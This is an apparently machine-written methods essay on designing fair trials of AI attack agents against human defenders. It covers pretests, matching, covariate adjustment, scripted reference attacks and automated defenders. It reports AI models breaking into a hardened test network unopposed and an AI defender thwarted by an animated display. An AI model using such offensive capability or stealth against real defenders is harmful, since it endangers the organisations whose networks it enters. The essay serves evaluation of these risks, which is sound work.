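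Screening by certificate can miss very good people. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) lists its human participants' qualifications, and one participant with no certificate listed had found a serious vulnerability in an application with at least 10,000 users. The paper defends certificates as reliable signs of competence because employers prefer and pay more for people who hold them. This shows that employers value certificates, but it doesn't show that certificates reliably indicate competence.

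In mixed screening, certificate holders skip the test, so the organisers have no scores for them. The GAMBiT results suggest that test scores are informative even when the certificate is taken into account. A trial that needs to balance its groups by skill should therefore test everyone.

### What hiring staff think of defensive certificates

Evidence on certificates for defenders is mostly opinion. *Efficacy of Incident Response Certification in the Workforce* (Jarocki, 2021) surveyed people who hire, select or observe incident responders. The main questions were answered by 73 people, about half of them managers, and some later questions by 62 or 63.

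Of the 73 respondents, 56% clearly preferred candidates with an incident response certificate, and another 19% slightly preferred them. On a scale from 1 (no preference) to 5, managers averaged 3.08 and non-managers 2.36.

| Use of a certificate in hiring | Probably or definitely yes |
|---|---|
| Verifies effort to study incident response | 85% |
| Breaks ties between equal candidates | 65% |
| Simplifies vetting | 65% |
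| Verifies knowledge | 57% |
| Verifies ability to do the job | 26% |

Most respondents saw a certificate as evidence of effort, and only a quarter saw it as evidence of ability. Consistent with this view, 55 of 62 respondents said that new responders received the same training with or without a certificate, although some of that training would be specific to the organisation, so everyone would need it.

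The survey design probably favoured certificates. Jarocki recruited respondents through social networking and ended the survey early for anyone who had played no part in observing or choosing a certified candidate. This excluded managers who had only hired people without certificates. More importantly, the dissertation's main hypothesis was that certificates can be a useful criterion for selecting responders, but its null hypothesis was that employers don't prefer certified candidates. These hypotheses address different questions, since employers could prefer a certificate that doesn't predict performance. Jarocki did not measure any responder's performance, but suggested a larger study with performance evaluations and tests.

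The respondents did favour practical exams, with 87% calling a practical component at least somewhat important. Jarocki also cites a 2017 British study by Knowles and colleagues that rated virtual labs the most effective form of assessment and multiple-choice papers the least. But when describing a good incident responder, respondents mentioned networking, analysis and communication most often and seldom mentioned attacking skills, which is another reason to be careful about choosing defenders by OSCP.

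### Certificates and measured performance

The only direct comparison of certifications with defenders' performance comes from the Cyber Shield exercise. *Predicting proficiency in cyber defense team exercises* (Henshel, Deckard and colleagues, 2016) examined how quickly participants detected and dealt with attacks. According to Jarocki, people with Security+ detected attacks faster. People with A+ or Network+, which cover computer support and networking, were no faster at detecting attacks but took less time to finish dealing with them.

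Jarocki calls these results contradictory and mentions poor monitoring data and overcautious participants as possible reasons. A security certificate might plausibly help with detection, but then it should arguably help with the response too. One person can hold all three certificates, which makes their effects hard to separate, and in a team exercise a colleague may have contributed to a quick detection. Jarocki's summary doesn't include the size of the differences, so they can't be compared with the GAMBiT results. Participants thought understanding their job was more useful than having a certificate.

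Security+ is also fairly basic. In Jarocki's survey, 82% of respondents who knew it rated it as novice level. It might help distinguish beginners from people with some training, but probably not good analysts from excellent ones.

No published study appears to relate GIAC certificates, CISSP or a practical certificate for defenders to measured performance in detection or response. Scores on the SANS aptitude test correlated with scores on a GIAC exam for incident handlers, but the exam was the outcome rather than the predictor. *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* recorded students' roles and years of competing but not their certificates.

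A recent review of incident response research also suggests that certificates have had little attention. In *SoK*, Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) sorted the findings of 105 studies into categories. The human factors categories include knowledge and skills, motivation, confidence and handling stress, but none is specifically about certification. However, the review left out military organisations and studies that dealt only with detection, so it would have missed research like that at Cyber Shield.

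Cyber Shield would be a good place to collect better evidence. DVIDS reports that one year's exercise had more than 800 participants, and that it offers courses for Security+, Linux+ and CISSP as well as a cyber range to test defenders. Organisers could compare individual performance with exam scores, not just passes. They would have to record who earned a certificate that week, because a defender who has just taken a course may do better than one who passed the exam years ago.

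For now, a recruiter who wants good defenders has more reason to trust a hands-on test of defence than a certificate. Candidates could sort a set of alarms into real and false, then reconstruct one incident from its logs, which would measure detection and response separately. The set should include a couple of dozen real attacks, because a score based on only a few is unreliable.

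## Choosing and balancing human defenders for trials of AI attack agents

When an AI agent attacks a network that people are defending, the result depends on the skill of both sides. A hands-on test can measure the defenders' skill before the trial, and organisers can use the scores to give each attacker equally skilled defenders. Recent events with AI agents and human specialists have produced many rankings, but much less information about how skilled the defenders were beforehand.

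### What recent events recorded

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026, ten teams of eight students defended a network against security veterans, who used AI agents to plant malware and look for ways in (The Star, *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown*, 2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, arranged an eleventh defending team of up to 32 AI agents, which worked largely by themselves and finished seventh.

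Each student team had won a regional contest, so results from a hands-on test of defence already existed, but nothing in the article suggests that the organisers used them to balance the competition. The attackers weren't balanced either, since two of the veterans attacked the AI team while the others attacked the students. Seventh place may therefore partly reflect which attackers the team faced.

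Anthropic reports similar problems from 2025, when Claude came 10th of 28 teams in a regional qualifier and sixth of nine in the regional final. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the students. In the final, only the students had to defend security cameras and other physical devices.

In October 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies held one of its Standoff exercises, in which defenders spent eight hours reconstructing attacks by people and by AI agents. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* ("AI has entered the cyber range"), describes the teams only by industry, such as banking, retail and telecommunications. The company also entered its own automated defender, MaxPatrol O2, but published no score for comparison with the human teams.

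NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia also brought AI agents into its Crossed Swords exercise (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). Crossed Swords trains people for offensive operations, so it is a less obvious place to learn about defenders.

The best-documented participants were the ten professional penetration testers in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, but they were attackers too. The researchers chose them by questionnaire, without a skills test, and published their certificates, past discoveries and ratings of their own hacking skill. The self-ratings correlated at 0.62 with scores in the study, but with ten people the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.90.

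The ten professionals scored between 25 and 111 points for the weaknesses they found in a university's network. The best AI agent scored 95, more than nine of them. It would have looked ordinary if compared with only the top three people, who averaged 96, and three times as good as a professional if compared with only the bottom three, who averaged 30. The study also provides little evidence about defence, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

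Neither The Star nor Antipov mentions testing individual defenders' skills before the event or grouping defenders by skill. Grouping by skill is practical, though. The organisers of the Czech incident exercises that Borchers and colleagues studied balanced their student teams by skill, although those exercises had no AI attacker.

### A hardened network with nobody on watch

One of the most impressive recent results for AI attackers came from a test with no human defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2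 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy had endpoint protection (software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual machines), but it had no security operations centre (a team that monitors alerts) and no human or AI incident response (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI's ranges at that time also lacked active defenders, and agents were not penalised for setting off alerts, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

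These models can therefore get through a well-secured network if nobody interferes, but the test couldn't show whether a competent defender would have noticed them in time. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which would have given defenders plenty of opportunity to notice, but an agent that expected opposition might have been stealthier.

These attacks can also be too long for a single session. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but its median run would outlast an eight-hour session. Organisers would need teams working in shifts, or would have to start the trial with the attacker already inside the network.

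### Choosing the outcome

The organisers have to decide what they will measure before any attack, because a different main outcome might produce a different winner. At Standoff, for example, the team NullSec won because it preserved the most profit for the simulated business. APT DOM received an award for the speed and completeness of its investigation, and beCloud for identifying the source of the attacks most accurately.

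Detection speed alone can be a misleading measure of defender skill. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), AI agents defended simulated networks against an AI attacker. On an enterprise network, a small model detected the attacker ten times faster than a larger one. But the small model failed to replace passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

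An average detection time leaves out defenders who never detect the attack. If nine of ten defenders notice a scripted attack after an average of three hours, and four of ten notice an AI agent after an average of one hour, the AI agent looks easier to detect by this measure, even though six of the ten never notice it. The share of defenders who detect the attack within a fixed time, such as eight hours, avoids this problem.

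A detection should count only if the defender points to something the attacker did. Some sessions should contain no attack, so that the organisers can measure false alarms.

### Testing the defenders and teaching them the network

Each defender then takes a hands-on pretest, such as sorting alarms and reconstructing an incident from logs. Everyone should get the same alarms and incident, and neither should appear again in the trial. Years of experience are a poor substitute for this test because they predict performance weakly.

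Defenders also need time to learn what is normal on the network they will protect, and they should all get the same amount. The penetration tester who ranked first had done a lot of reconnaissance before receiving the study's equipment, but had also found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the head start rather than skill.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on research tasks, paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Defenders could similarly spend a day studying the network's diagrams and normal traffic, then take a short quiz. The organisers could also use the quiz scores to match defenders.

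### Matching defenders and assigning them at random

If the organisers split 20 defenders at random into two groups of ten, the groups' average pretest scores will differ by more than half a standard deviation about one time in four. If the pretest correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, a gap of half a standard deviation would by itself shift the result by 0.3 standard deviations.

Blocking prevents most of this. The organisers rank the defenders by pretest score, group those with adjacent scores into small blocks, and assign people at random within each block. Suppose eight defenders score 92, 88, 81, 79, 66, 63, 50 and 47. The organisers pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then toss a coin for each pair to decide who faces the AI agent and who faces the comparison attacker. However the coins land, the two groups' averages will differ by at most 3 points. A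 plain random split could produce a difference as large as 28.5 points.

Blocks of four work better than pairs when people drop out, because losing one person from a pair leaves the other without a match. Dropping out is common in this kind of research. In the GAMBiT hacking experiment, 39 of the 100 people who passed the skills test didn't finish. Organisers should assign defenders to attackers as late as possible, ideally on the morning of the trial, because people who leave before they know which attacker they will face can't bias the comparison.

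Random assignment is still necessary after matching, because two people with the same score can differ in other ways, such as how well they know Windows or how well they slept. If organisers choose who faces the AI agent, even with good intentions, they may favour one side on something the pretest didn't measure.

The comparison attacker could be a script, an older AI agent or a group of human specialists. The specialists would provide a human baseline, a measurement of how well people do on the same task as the AI. Wei, Paskov and colleagues argued in *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (2025) that researchers should design, carry out and report such comparisons much more carefully.

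*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Researchers running a cyber trial should publish the same details about the human attackers, and also about the defenders, whose skill determines how hard the test was.

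Each defender could instead face both attackers, in random order, which can greatly reduce the number of defenders needed. If defenders' results in the two sessions correlate at 0.5, then 25 defenders who face both attackers give as precise a comparison as 100 who face one each. But a defender who has just caught one intruder will be more alert to the next and will know the network better. The organisers would need two equally difficult networks and a gap between sessions, and even then the second session might not be comparable with the first.

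### What the pretest is worth

Pretest scores can also make the final comparison more precise. The usual method, covariate adjustment, is to fit an equation to the results:

$$\text{outcome} = a + b \times \text{attacker} + c \times \text{pretest} + \text{error}$$

Here "attacker" is 1 for defenders who faced the AI agent and 0 for the others, so b is the estimated difference between the two attackers for defenders with the same pretest score. Some of the variation in outcomes comes from differences in skill that the pretest has already measured. If the pretest correlates at r with the outcome, the adjustment removes r² of the variance. The same precision without a pretest would take more people by a factor of

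$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

The table applies this to 100 defenders, with half facing each attacker. The last column shows roughly how big the true difference between the attackers must be, in standard deviations, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Correlation of pretest with outcome | Variance removed | 100 defenders are worth | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 0.56 |
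| 0.344 | 12% | 113 | 0.53 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 125 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 156 | 0.45 |

The figure of 0.344 comes from the GAMBiT skills test, and combining that test with a certificate gives about 0.45. Both figures are for attackers. The figure of 0.6 is only a hope, because no one has published an equivalent figure for a hands-on test of defenders.

If pretest scores correlate with trial performance at 0.344, the extra precision from a pretest might not justify the effort. If the trial takes each defender ten hours and the pretest takes two, 1,200 hours of defenders' time is enough for either 120 untested defenders or 100 tested ones. The 100 tested defenders give as much precision as 113 untested ones if the correlation is 0.344, and as much as 156 if it is 0.6. The two options give equal precision at a correlation of about 0.41. However, good defenders may be harder to find than the money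 to pay them, and the pretest is also needed for matching defenders and describing the panel.

Unreliable measurement reduces the gain. Suppose defenders' true skill on the pretest correlates at 0.6 with their true skill in the trial, but the pretest has a reliability of 0.6 and the trial outcome 0.7. The expected correlation between the actual scores is

$$0.6 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.7} \approx 0.39$$

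The 100 defenders then give as much precision as 118 would without the pretest, instead of 156. Doubling the pretest's length would raise its reliability to about 0.75 and the equivalent number of defenders to 123. With the original pretest and one attack per defender, outcome reliability might be only 0.3, and the equivalent number would fall to about 107. Using more attacks per defender may therefore improve precision more than lengthening the pretest.

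A yes-or-no outcome also loses information. If half the defenders detect the attack, recording only detection instead of a graded score would reduce a correlation of 0.6 to about 0.48, and the panel's value from 156 to 130. The organisers could also record how much of the attack each defender uncovered.

In a randomised trial, an unreliable pretest makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. But it does bias the result if the groups differed in skill from the start, as when one organisation tests an AI agent on students and another tests a script on professionals. Adjusting for a pretest with a reliability of 0.6 would remove only about 60% of the gap in skill, and the rest would look like a difference between the attackers.

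Organisers should choose the adjustment before they see any results, so that they can't try several and keep the most flattering one. In small trials, they should adjust for very few variables. With 20 defenders assigned purely at random, adjusting for a score that predicts nothing increases the variance of the comparison by about 6% on average. Blocking on the same score avoids most of this increase, and it is most useful in small trials, where random assignment often produces unbalanced groups.

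### When teams defend

Most large networks have a team of defenders, and a trial then produces one result per team, so 100 people in 20 teams of five give 20 results. Organisers should assign whole teams at random. With ten teams per attacker, they could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations. The collegiate competition had 80 students in only ten teams, plus one team of AI agents.

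The pretest should ideally be a team exercise too, because an average of individual scores doesn't measure how well people share information. Five good investigators may still do badly as a team if they don't tell each other what they have found. For the collegiate teams, results from the regional contests could have served as the pretest.

If the organisers form the teams themselves, they can use individual scores to make the teams about equally strong, for example by putting one person from each fifth of the ranking on every team. This makes it easier to compare attackers, but the organisers can no longer test how an agent does against weak and strong teams.

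### Results at each level of skill

An average success rate can hide the most useful finding, which is how an AI agent's success varies with defender skill. For example, an agent might escape detection by 80% of the weakest third of defenders, 50% of the middle third and 10% of the strongest third. Its average success rate would be 47%, which is close to the actual rate only for the middle group.

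Separate figures for each skill level would also help readers apply the result to their own staff. A bank whose defenders are 70% strong, 20% middling and 10% weak could expect the same agent to escape detection about 25% of the time. The bank's staff would first have to take the same pretest, or one the organisers had matched to it.

Testing whether an agent's advantage is bigger against the weaker half of the panel than against the stronger half takes about four times as many defenders as detecting an overall advantage of the same size. In most trials, the figures for each skill level will therefore be rough descriptions, and the organisers should publish them with their intervals.

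### Calibrating panels with a reference attack

Two trials with different defenders are hard to compare. If one panel of defenders detects an AI agent in 27% of sessions and another panel detects a newer agent in 12%, the newer agent may be stealthier, or the second panel may be less skilled.

A scripted reference attack can help separate these explanations. The script might log in with a stolen password, create an administrator account and copy a database to an outside address, using the same commands at the same intervals every time. Organisers run it against part of every panel. It can also serve as the comparison attacker, so it may not require extra defenders.

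A simple model places defenders and attacks on the same scale:

$$P(\text{detect}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{skill}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

A defender has a 50% chance of detecting an attack whose difficulty equals the defender's skill. The chance is 73% if the defender's skill is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. These probabilities come from a simpler version of the formula behind the adaptive Cyber Test.

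Suppose the first panel detected the reference attack in 73% of sessions and the first AI agent in 27%. If the panel's members are equally skilled, they are one unit above the reference attack and one unit below the agent, so the agent is two units harder to detect than the reference attack. The second panel detected the reference attack in 50% of sessions. The model predicts that this panel would have detected the first agent in 12% of sessions, the same rate at which it detected the newer agent. The newer agent is therefore no harder to detect than the first, and the second panel is weaker.

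Real panels contain people of different abilities, so a panel's average skill is not enough to predict its detection rate. If half of a panel is two units above an attack and half is two units below it, the panel detects the attack 50% of the time, the same as a uniform panel whose skill matches the difficulty. If the attack is one unit harder, the uniform panel's rate falls to 27%, but the mixed panel's falls only to 39%. Analysts should fit the model to individual results, using the pretest as evidence of each person's skill, rather than to the panel's average.

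The estimates are also imprecise. If 40 defenders face each attack and about half detect it, the estimated difference in difficulty between two attacks has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 units. Two attacks that appear equally hard could easily differ by half a unit.

The model's main assumption is that the same skill helps against every attack. An AI agent might work so fast that careful investigators lose their advantage, or use methods so unusual that experience with ordinary intruders helps little. The organisers can test the assumption by comparing how well the pretest predicts detection of the script and of the AI agent. If it predicts one well and the other hardly at all, a single scale of difficulty doesn't fit. The model also ignores false alarms, so a defender who reports everything would seem to have unlimited skill.

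An AI agent can be harder to defend against in some runs than in others, since it can take a different route each time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost three times as long as its fastest. Each defender or team should therefore face a fresh run. If 40 defenders all watched a recording of one run, the trial would measure that run precisely but would be a poor measure of the agent overall. A recorded attacker also can't react to what defenders do.

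Reference attacks also need protection from exposure. Once defenders have read about one or faced it before, it becomes easier to defend against, and every agent compared with it will look harder than it is. Organisers could keep two or three scripted reference attacks and replace one at a time, running the new one alongside the old to measure any difference in difficulty.

### Side effects of a pretest

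Taking a pretest can change how defenders perform in the trial. Defenders who have just reconstructed an intrusion may remember to check the login records when the trial begins, and a long test on the same day may leave them tired. Both groups take the same pretest, so these effects need not bias the comparison between attackers. But they could make defenders in both groups more alert, or more tired, than defenders normally are at work.

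Leaving a week between the pretest and the trial, and using a different type of incident in each, should reduce both effects. The organisers could also measure the effects by having some randomly chosen defenders skip the pretest. With 25 out of 100 skipping it, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.65 standard deviations, so it could miss a moderate one. Those 25 would also have no score for matching or adjustment. This check makes more sense in a pilot study than in every trial.

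Small panels give imprecise results for each skill level. If twelve defenders are split evenly across three skill levels and two attackers, only two defenders at each level face each attacker. If the AI agent escapes both defenders at the top level, the 95% interval for its success rate against such people runs from 16% to 100%. For a panel this small, matching defenders in pairs and publishing each defender's pretest score and result is better than reporting averages for three levels.

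### Defenders who use AI tools

Many defenders now work with AI tools, so employers may learn little about their own staff from a trial that bans these tools. But defenders may rank differently on a pretest taken without AI than in a trial where they use it.

*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a November 2025 hacking contest that set the same challenges to teams with and without AI. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. If this also applied to defenders, AI tools would narrow the gap between weak and strong ones, and a pretest taken without AI would predict trial outcomes less well.

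This evidence is indirect because the contest compared different teams, not the same people with and without AI, and the two groups may already have differed in skill. At a larger contest in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, compared with 54 teams in the whole event. Pogorelec points out that this doesn't show the agents caused the high rankings, since the strongest teams may have adopted AI first.

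A pretest taken without AI can be less useful when defenders will use AI in the trial. Suppose the pretest correlates at 0.6 with unaided performance, which correlates at 0.7 with performance using AI. If the pretest is related to performance using AI only through unaided performance, the two correlate at 0.42. Adjusting for the pretest then makes 100 defenders as informative as 121 without adjustment, compared with 156 if the correlation were 0.6.

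The simplest solution is for defenders to take the pretest with the same AI tools they will have in the trial. Everyone should have the same version, the same spending limit and some time to practise. *TasteVal* partly restricted AI use, giving its human experts the same AI coding tool as the systems they competed with but forbidding them to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A defence trial could similarly allow AI to search logs but not to decide whether an alert is real. The trial would then still test human judgement, but it would be less like how many defenders work.

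### Automated defenders as a fixed comparison

AI agents can also replace the human defenders. They don't get tired or remember earlier trials, and organisers can run them hundreds of times. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attacked the same networks with and without AI defenders, which isolates the effect of the defence as few human exercises do.

On two simulated networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the AI attacker captured every target when there was no defence and none against the most effective defence. But these sessions lasted only 60 minutes, so a defender that only delayed the attacker could have appeared to stop it. In a military intelligence scenario without a time limit, the number of machines lost fell from 16 to zero. In the enterprise scenario, the larger model cut the number of machines lost by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. The researchers work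 for companies that sell security AI and cyber ranges, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see it as an advantage that AI defenders will improve along with AI attackers, because the test will stay difficult. But this also makes results harder to compare over time. If an attacker succeeds in 40% of runs this year and its successor succeeds in 40% next year against a better defender, the successor is more capable but its score is the same. Organisers could keep one version of the defender unchanged for comparison and run an up-to-date version beside it. The unchanged version has to run on the organisers' own computers, since a company can alter or withdraw a model that it hosts.

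An automated defender can't replace the human panel, because it may fail in ways that people don't. In one of the 2025 competitions, Claude could never log in to one server because it displayed an animated aquarium that filled Claude's context window with pictures of fish. An attacker that exploited a weakness like this would score very well against the AI defender, even though a person would probably ignore the animation.

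AI and human defenders work best together. Organisers could run an attack agent many times both with no defender and against the unchanged AI defender, and fewer times against the human panel. If the same attacks were difficult for the AI defender and the human panel in several trials, organisers could test later agents against the AI defender first and save the human defenders for the agents that beat it.
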